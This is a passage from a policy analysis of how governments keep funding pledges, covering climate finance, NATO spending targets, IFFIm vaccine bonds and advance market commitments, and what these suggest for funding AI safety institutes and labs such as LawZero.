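A pro rata clause may still be useful before anyone has paid. A finance ministry that fears having to cover other donors' shares can pledge more if it knows it can cut its payment when they cut theirs. But a ministry that wants to pay less for other reasons can use another donor's arrears as an excuse. Capping the amount that donors may withhold would limit how far one donor's shortfall spreads to the others, but it would also weaken the deterrent against falling short.

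### What does a good payment record prove?

Scholars of international law disagree about how to interpret records like that of the 2019 round, in which governments paid 99.8% of their pledges. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep their agreements, and that when they fail, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and conditions that change between the promise and the deadline. They thought clearer rules, better reporting and practical help would do more good than punishment.

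George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They judged an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states gain more by cheating on them.

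A perfect record of paying small pledges is little evidence that states will pay large ones. In the five-state example, if each state pledges $1 million, a state gains $600,000 by not paying, and embarrassment might be enough to prevent that. If each pledges $10 million, it gains $6 million, and the same embarrassment may no longer be enough.

Limited capacity explains very little of the money missing from the Green Climate Fund. The United States and Britain cancelled pledges worth about $5 billion, which they could have paid but chose to spend on something else. Peru and Colombia, where a lack of capacity is at least plausible, account for $11 million. Changing conditions explain Britain's cancellation somewhat better, since its security worries had grown, but if any change of priorities counts as a change in conditions, the same explanation would excuse almost every broken pledge.

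Ambiguity is a better explanation for the $100 billion goal, where Oxfam and the OECD can look at the same loans and disagree about whether donors kept their promise. Obligations to the Green Climate Fund are also open to interpretation. GCFWatch reports that the French board member argued in June 2026 that developed countries must provide climate finance but need not give it to this Fund. But governments wrote the vague wording themselves, and they may have preferred a promise they could later interpret generously, which is closer to what Downs and colleagues would expect.

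The 2019 round is hard to reconcile with the argument that governments kept their pledges only because the pledges were small. Britain, Germany, Sweden and Denmark each pledged exactly twice as much in their own currencies as in 2014, and Norway pledged slightly more than twice as much. If the argument were right, doubling the pledges should have caused at least some defaults, but all five governments paid in full.

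Whether a larger pledge to the Fund means more climate spending depends on where the extra money came from. If Germany took its additional €750 million from other climate projects in its aid budget, it doubled its pledge without spending more on the climate overall. Oxfam's finding on relabelled aid suggests this is possible, but the Fund's figures don't show whether it happened, because they don't include the rest of each country's budget.

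Donors' wider behaviour supports Downs and colleagues more clearly. Before 2026, governments had pledged around $42 billion a year in direct public finance, and the OECD counted $43.9 billion for 2024. As a group they met their pledges, although some missed their own targets and others exceeded them. Then they agreed to a goal three times as large, and most stopped making individual pledges. If the donors still making pledges deliver the full $12 billion a year they have promised, their record will look as good as before, but for less than a third of the money.

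Clear rules, which Chayes and Chayes would recommend, would help with the dispute over counting, but they would not have stopped either of the large cancellations. Dascal writes in a *Fordham International Law Journal* article that the American withdrawal adds to old concerns about relying on voluntary compliance. An arrears policy with real penalties might have made Britain hesitate, but it might also have led Britain to pledge less in 2023.

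Players in the Munich experiment promised less but invested more when the computer enforced their individual commitments, so smaller pledges would not necessarily mean less money.

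## NATO's spending targets

The five states in the earlier example all gained equally from the shared work, but real allies differ in size and in how much they want to be defended. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) worked out how these differences affect who pays. They wanted to explain why large members of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries, spent a bigger share of their income on defence than small members did. They thought national self-interest was enough to explain this, though some people attributed it to American moral superiority.

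### Why the largest ally pays most

Suppose three states share a good, such as deterrence, that protects all of them at once. Together they buy Q units, and each unit costs 1. The large state values the total at 60 × ln Q, the medium state at 30 × ln Q and the small state at 10 × ln Q. The natural logarithm, ln Q, rises more slowly as Q grows, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth about 60/Q to the large state.

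The three states together value one more unit at 100/Q, so they would do best to buy until Q reaches 100, where that value equals the cost. But a state that decides alone weighs the full cost against only its own benefit. The large state stops when Q reaches 60, and neither of the others buys more because another unit is worth less to them than it costs.

| State | Would buy without allies | Buys in the alliance | Value of one more unit when Q is 60 |
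|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Small | 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| All three | 100 | 60 | 1.67 |

The large state receives 60% of the benefit but pays the whole cost. Real allies rarely cut their defence spending to zero, partly because free protection leaves a country better off, and it may spend some of that gain on more defence. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore expected small allies to pay something, but less than their share.

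As a remedy, they also proposed splitting the cost of additional units in proportion to the benefit. If the medium state pays 30% of each unit beyond 60, another unit costs it 0.3, which is less than the unit is worth to it until Q reaches 100. The large state, paying 60%, and the small state, paying 10%, also want to stop at 100. Buying the extra 40 units this way leaves the large state better off by about 6.6, the medium state by 3.3 and the small state by 1.1. Splitting the entire bill in these proportions would be harder to agree on, because the medium and small states would be worse off than when they paid nothing.

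### The evidence from NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national income in 1964 and by the share of it they spent on defence. The United States ranked first on both measures, spending 9.0% of its income on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7%. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean they were identical. It was statistically significant, but there were plenty of exceptions. Portugal, for example, had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence share, while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola.

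By contrast, NATO members split the costs of pipelines, supply depots and other common infrastructure by negotiated percentages, and the smaller economies tended to pay more relative to their income (a correlation of −0.54). Relative to national income, Norway's share was seven times that of the United States. Cost-sharing may not be the only reason, since the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries.

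The theory also fitted the United Nations in 1961, when countries with larger economies were better at paying their assessed contributions. That is no longer true of the largest economy, the United States, which now owes the UN more than any other member does.

Economists later put more weight on the private benefits of defence. An army that deters a common enemy can also guard its own country's coast or fight a colonial war, and the more a government values these other uses, the less it gains by leaving defence to others. Olson and Zeckhauser had already concluded that distrust among allies may strengthen an alliance, because each member keeps larger forces for its own purposes.

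Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, found small, poor allies free riding on large, rich ones between 2011 and 2017, but they report that researchers had rarely seen this pattern after 1967. That year NATO adopted a doctrine that relied less on nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. A nuclear threat can protect every ally at once, whereas troops on one border cannot defend another at the same time. Sandler and Hartley (2001), in *Economics of alliances*, link burden-sharing to doctrine, weapons, threats and membership, so a result from 1964 need not hold in another decade.

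Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that what looks like free riding can instead reflect a low estimate of the threat or a bargain with the United States.

By 2026 some of the smallest allies were spending the largest shares of GDP. Lithuania and Estonia each expect to spend more than 5%, compared with about 3.2% for the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory can account for this, because they expected a country on an enemy's border to value defence more than its size would suggest. They also made an exception for periods of extreme insecurity, when a state may not cut its own forces as its allies add to theirs. But these allowances make the theory hard to refute, since unexpectedly high spending can always be explained by saying that the country values defence highly.

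### Counting the allies at 2%

NATO's best-known target applies to what each ally spends on defence, nearly all of it through its own budget, so an ally that misses the target does not owe NATO the shortfall. Members also pay into common funds, which came to about $5.2 billion in 2025, well under 1% of the allies' combined defence spending, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026).

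NATO defence ministers first agreed on a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence in 2006. At a summit in Wales in September 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, national leaders promised to "aim to move towards" it within a decade. In 2017 they agreed to draw up national plans to reach it, according to *Transatlantic Burden-Sharing* (Becker, 2017).

The table excludes Iceland, which has no armed forces.

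| Year | Allies at 2%, early estimate | Allies at 2%, latest count |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 3 of 27 |
| 2022 | – | 7 of 29 |
| 2023 | – | 10 of 30 |
| 2024 | 23 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
| 2025 | 31 of 31 | 28 of 31 |
| 2026 | 30 of 31 | – |

The counts for 2014 and 2022 are from CSIS. Those for 2023 and 2024 are from *NATO Hits Two-percent Spending Benchmark, Driven by Trump’s Push* (2025), an article in The New American, a partisan magazine. The early estimate for 2024 is based on the eight allies that Eunews (2025) listed as below 2% that June.

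In March 2026 NATO (2026) announced that all allies had reported meeting the 2% target for 2025. By July it had revised the figures for three of them downwards: Czechia to 1.86%, Slovenia to 1.57% and Albania to 1.48%. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, explains that the later figures use official spending data instead of the allies' plans. Five allies dropped out of the count of those meeting the target for 2024 and three out of the count for 2025, so the estimate of 30 for 2026 may well fall too. Only Slovenia is below 2% in that estimate, but ten allies are barely above it.

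Thirteen of the 31 allies missed the 2% target in 2024, the last year of the decade set in the Wales pledge. They may not have broken a promise, because the pledge's wording meant that any ally that raised the share of GDP it spent on defence had technically complied, as the defence intelligence company Janes points out. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, put the combined shortfall of the three allies that missed the target in 2025 at $800 million, according to Topky's *Rutte kritizuje obranné výdavky* (2026). That is 0.14% of the $571 billion that Europe and Canada spent.

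Most of the growth came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. CSIS calculates that, after inflation, spending by the European allies and Canada rose 33% between 2014 and 2022 and 54% between 2022 and 2025. That is 3.6% a year before the invasion and 15.5% a year after it.

### Fear, pressure or embarrassment?

Fear of attack explains when allies raised their defence spending and much of the difference between countries. The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) notes that the allies closest to Russia raised their spending fastest. Poland and the three Baltic states are four of the five allies expected to spend more than 3.5% of GDP on defence in 2026, and Greece is the fifth.

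Yet fear of Russia alone doesn't explain the rise in spending between 2014 and 2022. *The Time for Europe to Step Up Is Now* (Becker, Lute and Webster 2024) compares Denmark and Norway, which had made the Wales pledge, with Finland and Sweden, which faced at least as much danger from Russia but were not yet in NATO. Denmark and Norway increased their spending faster and by much more. The article also reports that reluctant governments had "temper tantrums" before they accepted the pledge, which would be strange if they had planned to ignore it. *Pledge and Forget?* (Becker 2024) tests more formally whether the pledge affected spending.

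This is some of the best evidence that a pledge without penalties can change what governments spend, but it comes from only four countries. Unlike their neighbours, Denmark and Norway were also exposed to American pressure and took part in NATO's joint planning, so the comparison can't isolate the pledge's effect. Moreover, Lute was the American ambassador to NATO when leaders made the pledge.

The effect of American pressure is harder to judge. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) examined presidents' statements alongside spending data and concluded that publicly criticising allies was at best ineffective and might reduce their contributions in the long run. Rutte, by contrast, said in 2025 that allies would never have agreed to a higher target without pressure from President Trump (Agence Europe, *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035*).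 But he also needed Trump's support for the alliance, which gave him a reason to credit Trump.

The two views are easier to reconcile if criticism differs from a threat to leave. In the three-state example, the medium state would buy 30 units if it believed that the large state would buy none. But it knows that the large state would then gain by buying another 30, so it has reason to doubt such a threat. Olson and Zeckhauser similarly doubted American threats because the United States would harm itself by carrying them out. If the large state really did lose interest, and came to value defence at 20 × ln Q instead of 60 × ln Q, the medium state would become the main payer and buy 30 units. The allies would pay more, but the alliance would have half as much defence.

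Trump's second term may have made such a loss of interest easier to believe. In June 2026 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe and said that US "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other countries met their targets. If he meant the US contribution to NATO's common funds, that is 14.9% of the total, or about $775 million a year, so the troop review is the more serious threat. Still, Trump can't have caused the whole increase. The German broadcaster DW reports that European and Canadian spending grew by more than 19% in 2025 for the second year in a row, and the first of those years ended before he returned to office.

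Published rankings probably matter less than either, though they seem to embarrass governments near the bottom. Slovenia's prime minister, Janez Janša, said before the July 2026 summit in Ankara that he would feel uncomfortable attending, according to the Macedonian outlet Republika. Nieuws.nl's *NAVO-uitgaven 2026* (2026) describes Czechia and Albania as raising their spending under heavy pressure before the same meeting. But NATO has published comparable figures since 1963, and only three allies were at 2% in 2014, so rankings evidently do little when governments feel safe.

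There is clearer evidence that the target itself influenced what governments reported. DW lists ten countries that reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP on defence for 2025. So many countries would be unlikely to report nearly the same figure if each had simply spent what its own security seemed to require. Governments may have raised spending just enough to meet the 2% target, or they may have counted just enough other items as defence spending to reach it.

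### The 5% target and Spain's exception

In June 2025, *The Hague Summit Declaration* committed NATO allies to a much higher target of spending 5% of GDP a year by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5% is for related purposes, including infrastructure, cyber defence and civil preparedness. Direct contributions to Ukraine's defence also count. The allies will review the arrangement in 2029.

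Allies must also submit annual plans showing steady progress. Rutte said at a press conference that NATO wanted to prevent a "hockey stick", in which spending stays flat for years and then shoots up before the deadline (NATO, 2025). If GDP stays constant, an ally that starts at 2% in 2025 and adds 0.15 percentage points a year reaches 3.5% in 2035 and spends a total of 28.25% of one year's GDP over the ten years. An ally that stays at 2% until the last year and then jumps to 3.5% would also meet a target that had only a deadline, but it would spend 21.5%, almost a quarter less.

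Before the summit, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, objected in a letter to Rutte that Spain could provide the military capabilities NATO wanted for less than 5% of GDP. Rutte (2025) replied that the agreement would let Spain choose its "own sovereign path" to those capabilities and the annual spending needed as a share of GDP. Sánchez presented this as an exemption, as does CSIS. Rutte later denied that Spain had any exception, according to *No Exceptions*, a partisan account in The European Conservative.

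The letter supports Sánchez on spending, because it lets Spain set the percentage, but Spain still has to deliver the capabilities, as Rutte said. Spain opposed the 5% target again at Ankara a year later. Robert Golob, then Slovenia's prime minister, similarly said at The Hague that his country's only commitment was its own parliament's resolution to spend 2% in 2025 and 3% by 2030 (Government of Slovenia, *Prime Minister Golob the declaration is beneficial to Slovenia*, 2025). Perot (2025) warned soon afterwards that the allies disputed how binding the targets were and that enforcement would be weak.

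NATO estimates that the European allies and Canada will spend 2.53% of their combined GDP on defence in 2026, up from 1.4% in 2014. Five allies are above 3.5%, but the average is still well below that. Janes, using its own definition of defence spending, puts the average at 2.4% in 2026 and forecasts that it will reach only 2.5% by 2030. A steady rise from 2.3% in 2025 to 3.5% in 2035 would reach 2.9% in 2030.

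### What governments counted to reach the target

A government below its target can spend more on defence or count more of its existing spending as defence. NATO's definition limits what it can count. The definition includes military pensions and research, counts coast guards and police only in proportion to the forces that have military training and equipment, and leaves out civil defence (NATO, 2026).

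Slovenia went beyond those limits. In February 2025 it expected to spend 1.53% of GDP on defence that year and 1.60% the next, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Minister Sajovic attends NATO defense ministers meeting in Brussels* (2025). It then reported 2.01% for 2025, an increase of 51% after inflation. NATO experts visited the country in February 2026, and in May Rutte wrote to Golob that the figure included projects outside the agreed definition. Without them, Slovenia had spent about 1.6% of GDP, around €300 million less than it reported. CE Report's *Mark Rutte accuses Slovenia of letting down NATO's collective security* (2026) covers the letter and the government's reply, which defended a "broader understanding of security and resilience".

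NATO's latest figures put Slovenia's defence spending at 1.57% of GDP for 2025 and 1.61% for 2026, almost exactly what the government had planned before it promised 2%. The promise raised planned spending by nearly half a percentage point of GDP, but by NATO's count it added only 0.04 points in 2025, or roughly €30 million.

The Czech case is more disputed. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said that Czechia had reported 2.01% for 2025 and 2.06% for 2026, but that NATO recognised only 1.85% and 1.78%. The previous government insisted that it had met the target, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target* (2026). Weeks later, NATO's July report put Czechia just above 2% for 2026. Bloomberg found no explanation in the report for the change, according to the Ukrainian outlet NV. The day after the report was published, Babiš promised at the NATO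 summit in Ankara to raise the budget by 36 billion koruna and reach 2% in 2027, which suggests that he didn't expect to reach it in 2026 (Government of the Czech Republic, *Prime Minister Babiš at the NATO Summit*, 2026).

Canada reached 2% by combining new spending with reclassification. It added about $9 billion in 2025 and moved some agencies under its defence department, according to Particle News' *NATO report shows all 32 allies met 2% in 2025* (2026). Governments also sometimes undercount their spending. Becker, Lute and Webster recall that Italian officials planned in 2016 to leave some new warships out of their equipment figures because they thought voters would object to the expense.

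Outside checks limit how far a government can overstate its spending. Becker and his co-authors found that NATO's historical figures closely match those of SIPRI, a Swedish research institute that compiles its own. But even after six decades of common accounting, counts of how many countries kept the promise differ. Janes, applying one definition to every member, counted 11 allies below 2% in 2025, while NATO counted three.

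The new 1.5% category will be harder to check, since NATO's published figures don't track it. Slovenia planned to count healthcare and artificial intelligence towards its wider defence spending (Government of Slovenia, *Statement by the Prime Minister, Robert Golob*, 2025). Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said that any increase in the next defence budget would go to projects such as roads and hospitals (Agence Europe, 2025). Some of this may help an army move or treat its wounded, but governments might have spent most of it anyway. Oxford Economics expects the category to bring little new money (*New NATO target in line with our previously revised forecast*, 2025).

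### Could AI safety have a 2% target?

Each NATO ally spends mainly at home on its own forces, as states do on their own AI institutes, and gets private benefits along with the shared ones. Governments could therefore adopt a target for national AI testing without sending money abroad or creating a common fund. The Nordic comparison suggests that such a target might raise spending even without penalties.

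AI safety work has no agreed spending target and no audited spending reports to show who had met one. Suppose governments chose 0.002% of GDP, roughly what Britain spends on AISI if its budget is £65 million and its GDP £3 trillion. The American share would be about $600 million a year, 60 times what Congress gives CAISI. But the United States could reach it immediately by counting a quarter of the budget proposed for its cybersecurity agency as AI safety spending. As with climate finance, who had kept the promise would depend on the definition. NATO had used a common definition for half a century before the Wales summit and has staff who can challenge a member's figures, but the AI institutes' network has no common definition and no staff with that role.

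Military spending is also a better measure of what an ally contributes than AI safety spending is of what a government contributes. Becker and his co-authors found that military spending strongly predicts the ships, aircraft and other major weapons a country has, and an attacker has to take the allies' combined forces into account. If ten AI institutes run the same test on the same model, they add little to what one would find, apart from a check on its method. A ranking by spending would also place a well-funded institute that kept its findings secret above a smaller one that published everything.

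## Vaccine bonds backed by legally binding pledges

Eleven governments have signed legally binding agreements to make scheduled payments for up to 20 years to the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity launched in 2006 to pay for vaccines in poor countries. This is a firmer kind of promise than a NATO spending target or a signed contribution to the Green Climate Fund. A NATO ally that misses its target doesn't owe anyone the difference, and Britain has so far faced no penalty for halving one such contribution to the fund.

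IFFIm sells bonds to investors and gives the money to Gavi, a vaccine alliance of governments, foundations and companies, which can spend it before the donors have paid their pledges. As the donors' payments arrive, IFFIm uses them to repay the bondholders with interest. IFFIm has no employees, because the World Bank manages its finances and Gavi handles its administration.

### A 20-year pledge of $10 million a year

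Suppose a government promises $10 million at the end of each year for 20 years, or $200 million in all. A later payment is worth less today, because money in hand could earn interest. According to IFFIm's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements*, the five-year bond it issued in April 2026 pays 4%. At that rate, the present value of the 20 payments is 10 × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.04, or $135.9 million.

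At the end of 2025, IFFIm could borrow up to 76.2% of the present value, which would be $103.6 million in this example. The rest protects bondholders in case donors pay less than expected. If IFFIm borrows $100 million and the rate stays at 4%, the government's payments clear the debt in just over 13 years, and the remaining money goes to Gavi.

| | Gavi receives each payment directly | IFFIm borrows $100m first |
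|---|---|---|
| Available at once | $0 | $100m |
| Available in years 1–13 | $130m | $0 |
| Available in years 14–20 | $70m | $69.8m |
| Total for vaccines | $200m | $169.8m |
| Interest | $0 | $30.2m |

Interest takes 15% of the pledge. In return, Gavi can vaccinate children now instead of up to 13 years later, when many of them would have been too old to benefit.

A government could instead borrow the money itself and give it to Gavi immediately, but it would also pay interest. Since 2006, IFFIm's bonds have cost on average only 0.1 percentage points a year more than its donors' own borrowing, or $100,000 a year on $100 million. This is evidence that investors trust the pledges, since they would demand much higher interest if they expected governments to default. The cushion also protects investors, so the interest rate doesn't reflect their trust alone.

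### What happens if a donor does not pay?

All three major rating agencies first gave IFFIm their top rating. Its ratings are now one to three steps lower (Aa1 from Moody's, AA from S&P and AA- from Fitch), mainly because the agencies downgraded some of its donors. Fitch Ratings' *International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm)* (2026) ties IFFIm's rating to Britain's. Britain and the donors rated above it still owe $2.6 billion, twice IFFIm's net debt.

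A government that refused to pay would be in material breach of its agreement, according to Fitch Ratings, but it would not be in default on its own bonds. Bondholders could not sue it, and the other donors would not have to cover its share. The government would face a legal claim for the money and probably some damage to its reputation among the investors it needs to borrow from.

Under these agreements, parliaments still vote on the budget each year. IFFIm's *Global Debt Issuance Programme* (2025), a prospectus for investors, explains that Britain pays from a budget Parliament approves annually and that Australia's parliament must appropriate money for every payment. If either parliament refused, its government would still owe the money. Canada might owe nothing without an appropriation, because Canadian law makes each payment subject to one. The World Bank allows for this when it calculates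 how much IFFIm can borrow.

The agreements also let donors pay less if certain countries fall into long-term arrears to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They list 71 mostly poor countries and give each a weight between 0.5% and 5%. While a listed country is in such arrears, donors can reduce their payments by its weight. Pakistan's weight is 5%, so if Pakistan were in arrears, a donor that owed $10 million could pay $9.5 million. No listed country has been in long-term arrears since Sudan cleared its debt to the IMF in 2021.

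The condition may also affect how treasuries record the obligation, because it makes the final amount uncertain. In the example, a treasury that counts the full pledge when the government signs would add as much as $200 million to its liabilities, while one that counts only the payments would record $10 million a year. Counting only the payments makes it easier for a government with a debt target to sign, but harder for voters to see how much of future budgets is already committed. Which method each donor uses is unconfirmed.

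### The payment record

By the end of 2025, governments had pledged $8.4 billion to IFFIm and paid $6 billion. Some of the rest is not due until the 2030s, and in its accounts IFFIm does not compare the total due with the total paid.

Other figures in the accounts suggest that the delivery ratio is close to 1. Donors have completed 11 of their 32 agreements, including one from 2006 under which Italy owed €473 million over 20 years. At the end of 2024, IFFIm valued the payments due in 2025 at $452 million, but it received $516 million. The dollar's fall during 2025 and IFFIm's cautious valuation of future payments can together explain the difference.

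Some payments have been late. Fitch Ratings reports that most delays were operational and lasted only days, but that one government paid several months late in 2019. IFFIm keeps enough cash and investments to cover a year of debt payments, and it says the delays did not affect its finances or credit ratings.

Britain's record with IFFIm is much better than its record with the Green Climate Fund. It has pledged £2.6 billion to IFFIm, about 42% of all donors' pledges. IFFIm's trustees signed its accounts 17 days after Britain told the climate fund about its cut, and the accounts mention no similar cut to the vaccine money. A harder test came in October 2026, when the first payment was due under a £461 million agreement that Boris Johnson's government signed in 2022. IFFIm's next accounts should show whether Britain paid.

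The binding agreements can't fully explain this record, because a government that doubts it will pay can decline to sign. The United States, for example, is not an IFFIm donor. Comparing Britain's behaviour towards the two funds partly avoids this problem, since the same government made both decisions. But Britain helped to found IFFIm and may care more about it. No donor has openly refused to pay, so nobody knows how enforceable the legal obligation would be in a dispute.

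### Gavi's ordinary pledges

Gavi gets about a sixth of its funding from IFFIm and most of the rest from ordinary grants. At a summit in June 2025, donors pledged more than $9 billion towards the $11.9 billion that Gavi wanted for 2026 to 2030. Five governments chose to give $767 million of this, less than 9%, through IFFIm. A year later, they were still completing the legal and budget procedures. Even donors that know the binding option well mostly avoid it, as one would expect from Reiter's argument about tied hands.

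Joe Biden's administration had pledged at least $1.58 billion for the same five years. In a video for the summit, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the United States would stop contributing until Gavi worked to "re-earn the public trust" (Devex's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr. says the US is cutting funding for Gavi*). Gavi's donors allocate their board seats according to financial commitments, and by January 2026 the United States had lost its seat (Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat as funding stalls*).

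An appropriation does not guarantee payment. Congress appropriated $600 million for Gavi for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but the administration withheld it. CIDRAP News' *US lawmakers seek answers on blocked funding for Gavi* reported that six senators from both parties wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask why.

The administration wanted Gavi to phase out vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. On 30 July 2026, Gavi (2026) announced that the United States intended to release the $600 million. The Washington Examiner's *Vaccine alliance Gavi sees $600 million in funding restored* reported that Gavi had agreed to move away from thimerosal faster and that the money would have expired on 30 September. Whether the United States has since paid is unconfirmed. At the time of the announcement, Gavi was about $1.9 billion short of its budget, according to The Pharma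 Letter's *USA to free up $600 million in withheld funding for vaccine alliance* (2026).

The United States got Gavi to change its policy by withholding a voluntary payment. IFFIm's donors have much less power to do this, because they owe their payments whether or not they like Gavi's choice of vaccines. The difference would matter for an AI safety fund, because a government might threaten to stop paying if the fund tested models from that government's own companies. But a government that wants to be able to make that threat is less likely to sign a binding pledge. The United States would also face a legal obstacle, because its agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated.

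### Paying only for a finished vaccine

In June 2009, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, Britain and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect against a leading cause of pneumonia. In this arrangement, donors promise to help buy a product before any company has supplied it, and they pay only if one does.

Without the promise, a company that built a factory to supply poor countries risked finding that those countries could not afford the vaccine, or that buyers would bargain the price down once the factory was built. Under the 2009 scheme, companies received $7 for each of the early doses, half of it from the donors' fund. In return, they had to keep supplying the vaccine for years at no more than $3.50 a dose. With a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, the fund's $1.5 billion was enough for about 430 million doses.

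The economist Michael Kremer and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. Pneumococcal vaccination in Gavi's countries also caught up with the global rate years faster than rotavirus vaccination, which had no advance market commitment. But the two vaccines differ in other ways, and Kremer had helped develop the idea of advance market commitments. The first two suppliers, Pfizer and GSK, had already developed their vaccines for richer markets, so the commitment did little to bring about their invention, though it may have sped up production and delivery.

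Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the price was too high and that donors were subsidising companies that already earned billions from these vaccines. Donors had to set the price without knowing the companies' costs. If a company would have supplied the early doses for $5, paying $7 for 430 million of them wasted about $860 million. If the company had needed $8, it would not have taken part, and the donors would have kept their money but got no vaccine.

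### What could carry over to AI safety?

Governments could use an advance market commitment to buy a test of whether an AI model would help someone build a chemical weapon. They might require that two institutes get the same result when they run the test separately, and that each run cost less than $50,000. If each of the five states in the earlier example promised $2 million for the first test to qualify, its developer could earn $10 million, and the states would owe nothing if no test qualified.

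The difficult part is specifying a test worth having. Researchers can check a vaccine by counting how many children fall ill, but they have no such count for an attack that has never happened. A developer could meet every written requirement with a test that misses the real danger, and the test might be out of date within a year as models change. Paying the developer a smaller sum each time an institute chose to use the test would help, especially if the institute had to cover part of the cost, because it would then have little reason to run a useless test. Payment for a technical standard would similarly have to depend on whether anyone adopted it. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published a detailed proposal of this kind for AI safety.

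The five states could also raise money by issuing bonds. If each made a binding pledge of $10 million a year for 20 years, they could raise about $518 million at 4% under IFFIm's borrowing limit. The World Bank's *Treasury Manager Report* estimates IFFIm's borrowing costs for bonds of at least $500 million, so the states could issue about one bond of that size. IFFIm spent around $5.6 million on financial management and governance in 2025, which would be 11% of the five states' combined yearly payments, so they would probably do better to use an existing institution than to set up their own.

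Raising the money early is useful only if the fund can spend it well. Few people can design these tests, so an extra $500 million might mostly raise their salaries. Taxpayers would also still be paying in the 2040s for tests of models that nobody had used for years, whereas many vaccines protect a child for a long time. The states could avoid the interest by keeping the binding agreements and leaving out the bonds. But then no investors would lose money if a state stopped paying, so it would be under less pressure to continue.

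Long commitments also bind later parliaments. Under Britain's £461 million agreement, the government that signed in 2022 could take credit for the pledge and leave the entire bill to its successors. Governments do something similar whenever they issue long-term debt, and voters may accept it for vaccines with proven benefits. The objection is stronger for AI safety, because nobody knows which research will matter in 15 years.

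A clause letting later governments reduce their payments would partly answer this objection, but it would make the pledge worth less to a lender. When IFFIm started in 2006, it valued its pledges 17.6% lower because of the IMF condition. The same reduction would cut the present value of the $10 million-a-year pledge from $135.9 million to about $112 million.

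## CERN and ITER: contributions fixed by treaty

IFFIm's donors are legally required to pay, but a country that gives IFFIm nothing doesn't lose access to anything. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, each combine a legal duty to pay with a machine that the members share. CERN has become the usual model for people who want governments to do AI research together.

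### What a "CERN for AI" would cost

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five concepts for such an organisation but found no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. Miles Brundage says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of governments and companies.

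The proposal most clearly devoted to safety is the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023. It would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to companies' models. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and wanted membership to broaden later. They did not propose a budget or a formula for dividing the cost.

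*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy AI that would also build models and license some of them to companies. The laboratory would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, national governments and private partners would provide most of this upfront. CFG suggests Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members from outside the EU but does not set national shares. If members divided the cost as CERN's do, Germany would owe about a fifth, or €6 billion to €7 billion over three years.

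Other proposals mainly aim to build powerful AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a project led by the United States and its allies to train the most advanced models. Belfield estimates that infrastructure on that scale would require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU and middle powers such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan pool the cost of developing AI.

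### What governments have offered

The closest case to a jointly funded safety laboratory is LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. It is building Scientist AI, a system meant to reason from evidence without goals of its own and to act as a check on other models. LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide "up to" C$300 million for researchers, computing and a new office in Berlin.

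Canada and Germany took about seven months to go from discussing a possible partnership to promising specific sums. In February, they named safe-by-design AI research such as LawZero's as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* then reported Canada's support for LawZero, which could not yet say how much money it wanted. By September, Canada had promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million (more than C$160 million), according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

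LawZero's announcement gives no minimum sum or payment dates. Germany's share may be hard to track. Only three of more than 80 lines in the digital ministry's part of the 2027 budget clearly concern AI, according to *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik. A web search found no line for LawZero, but the money could be part of a more general line.

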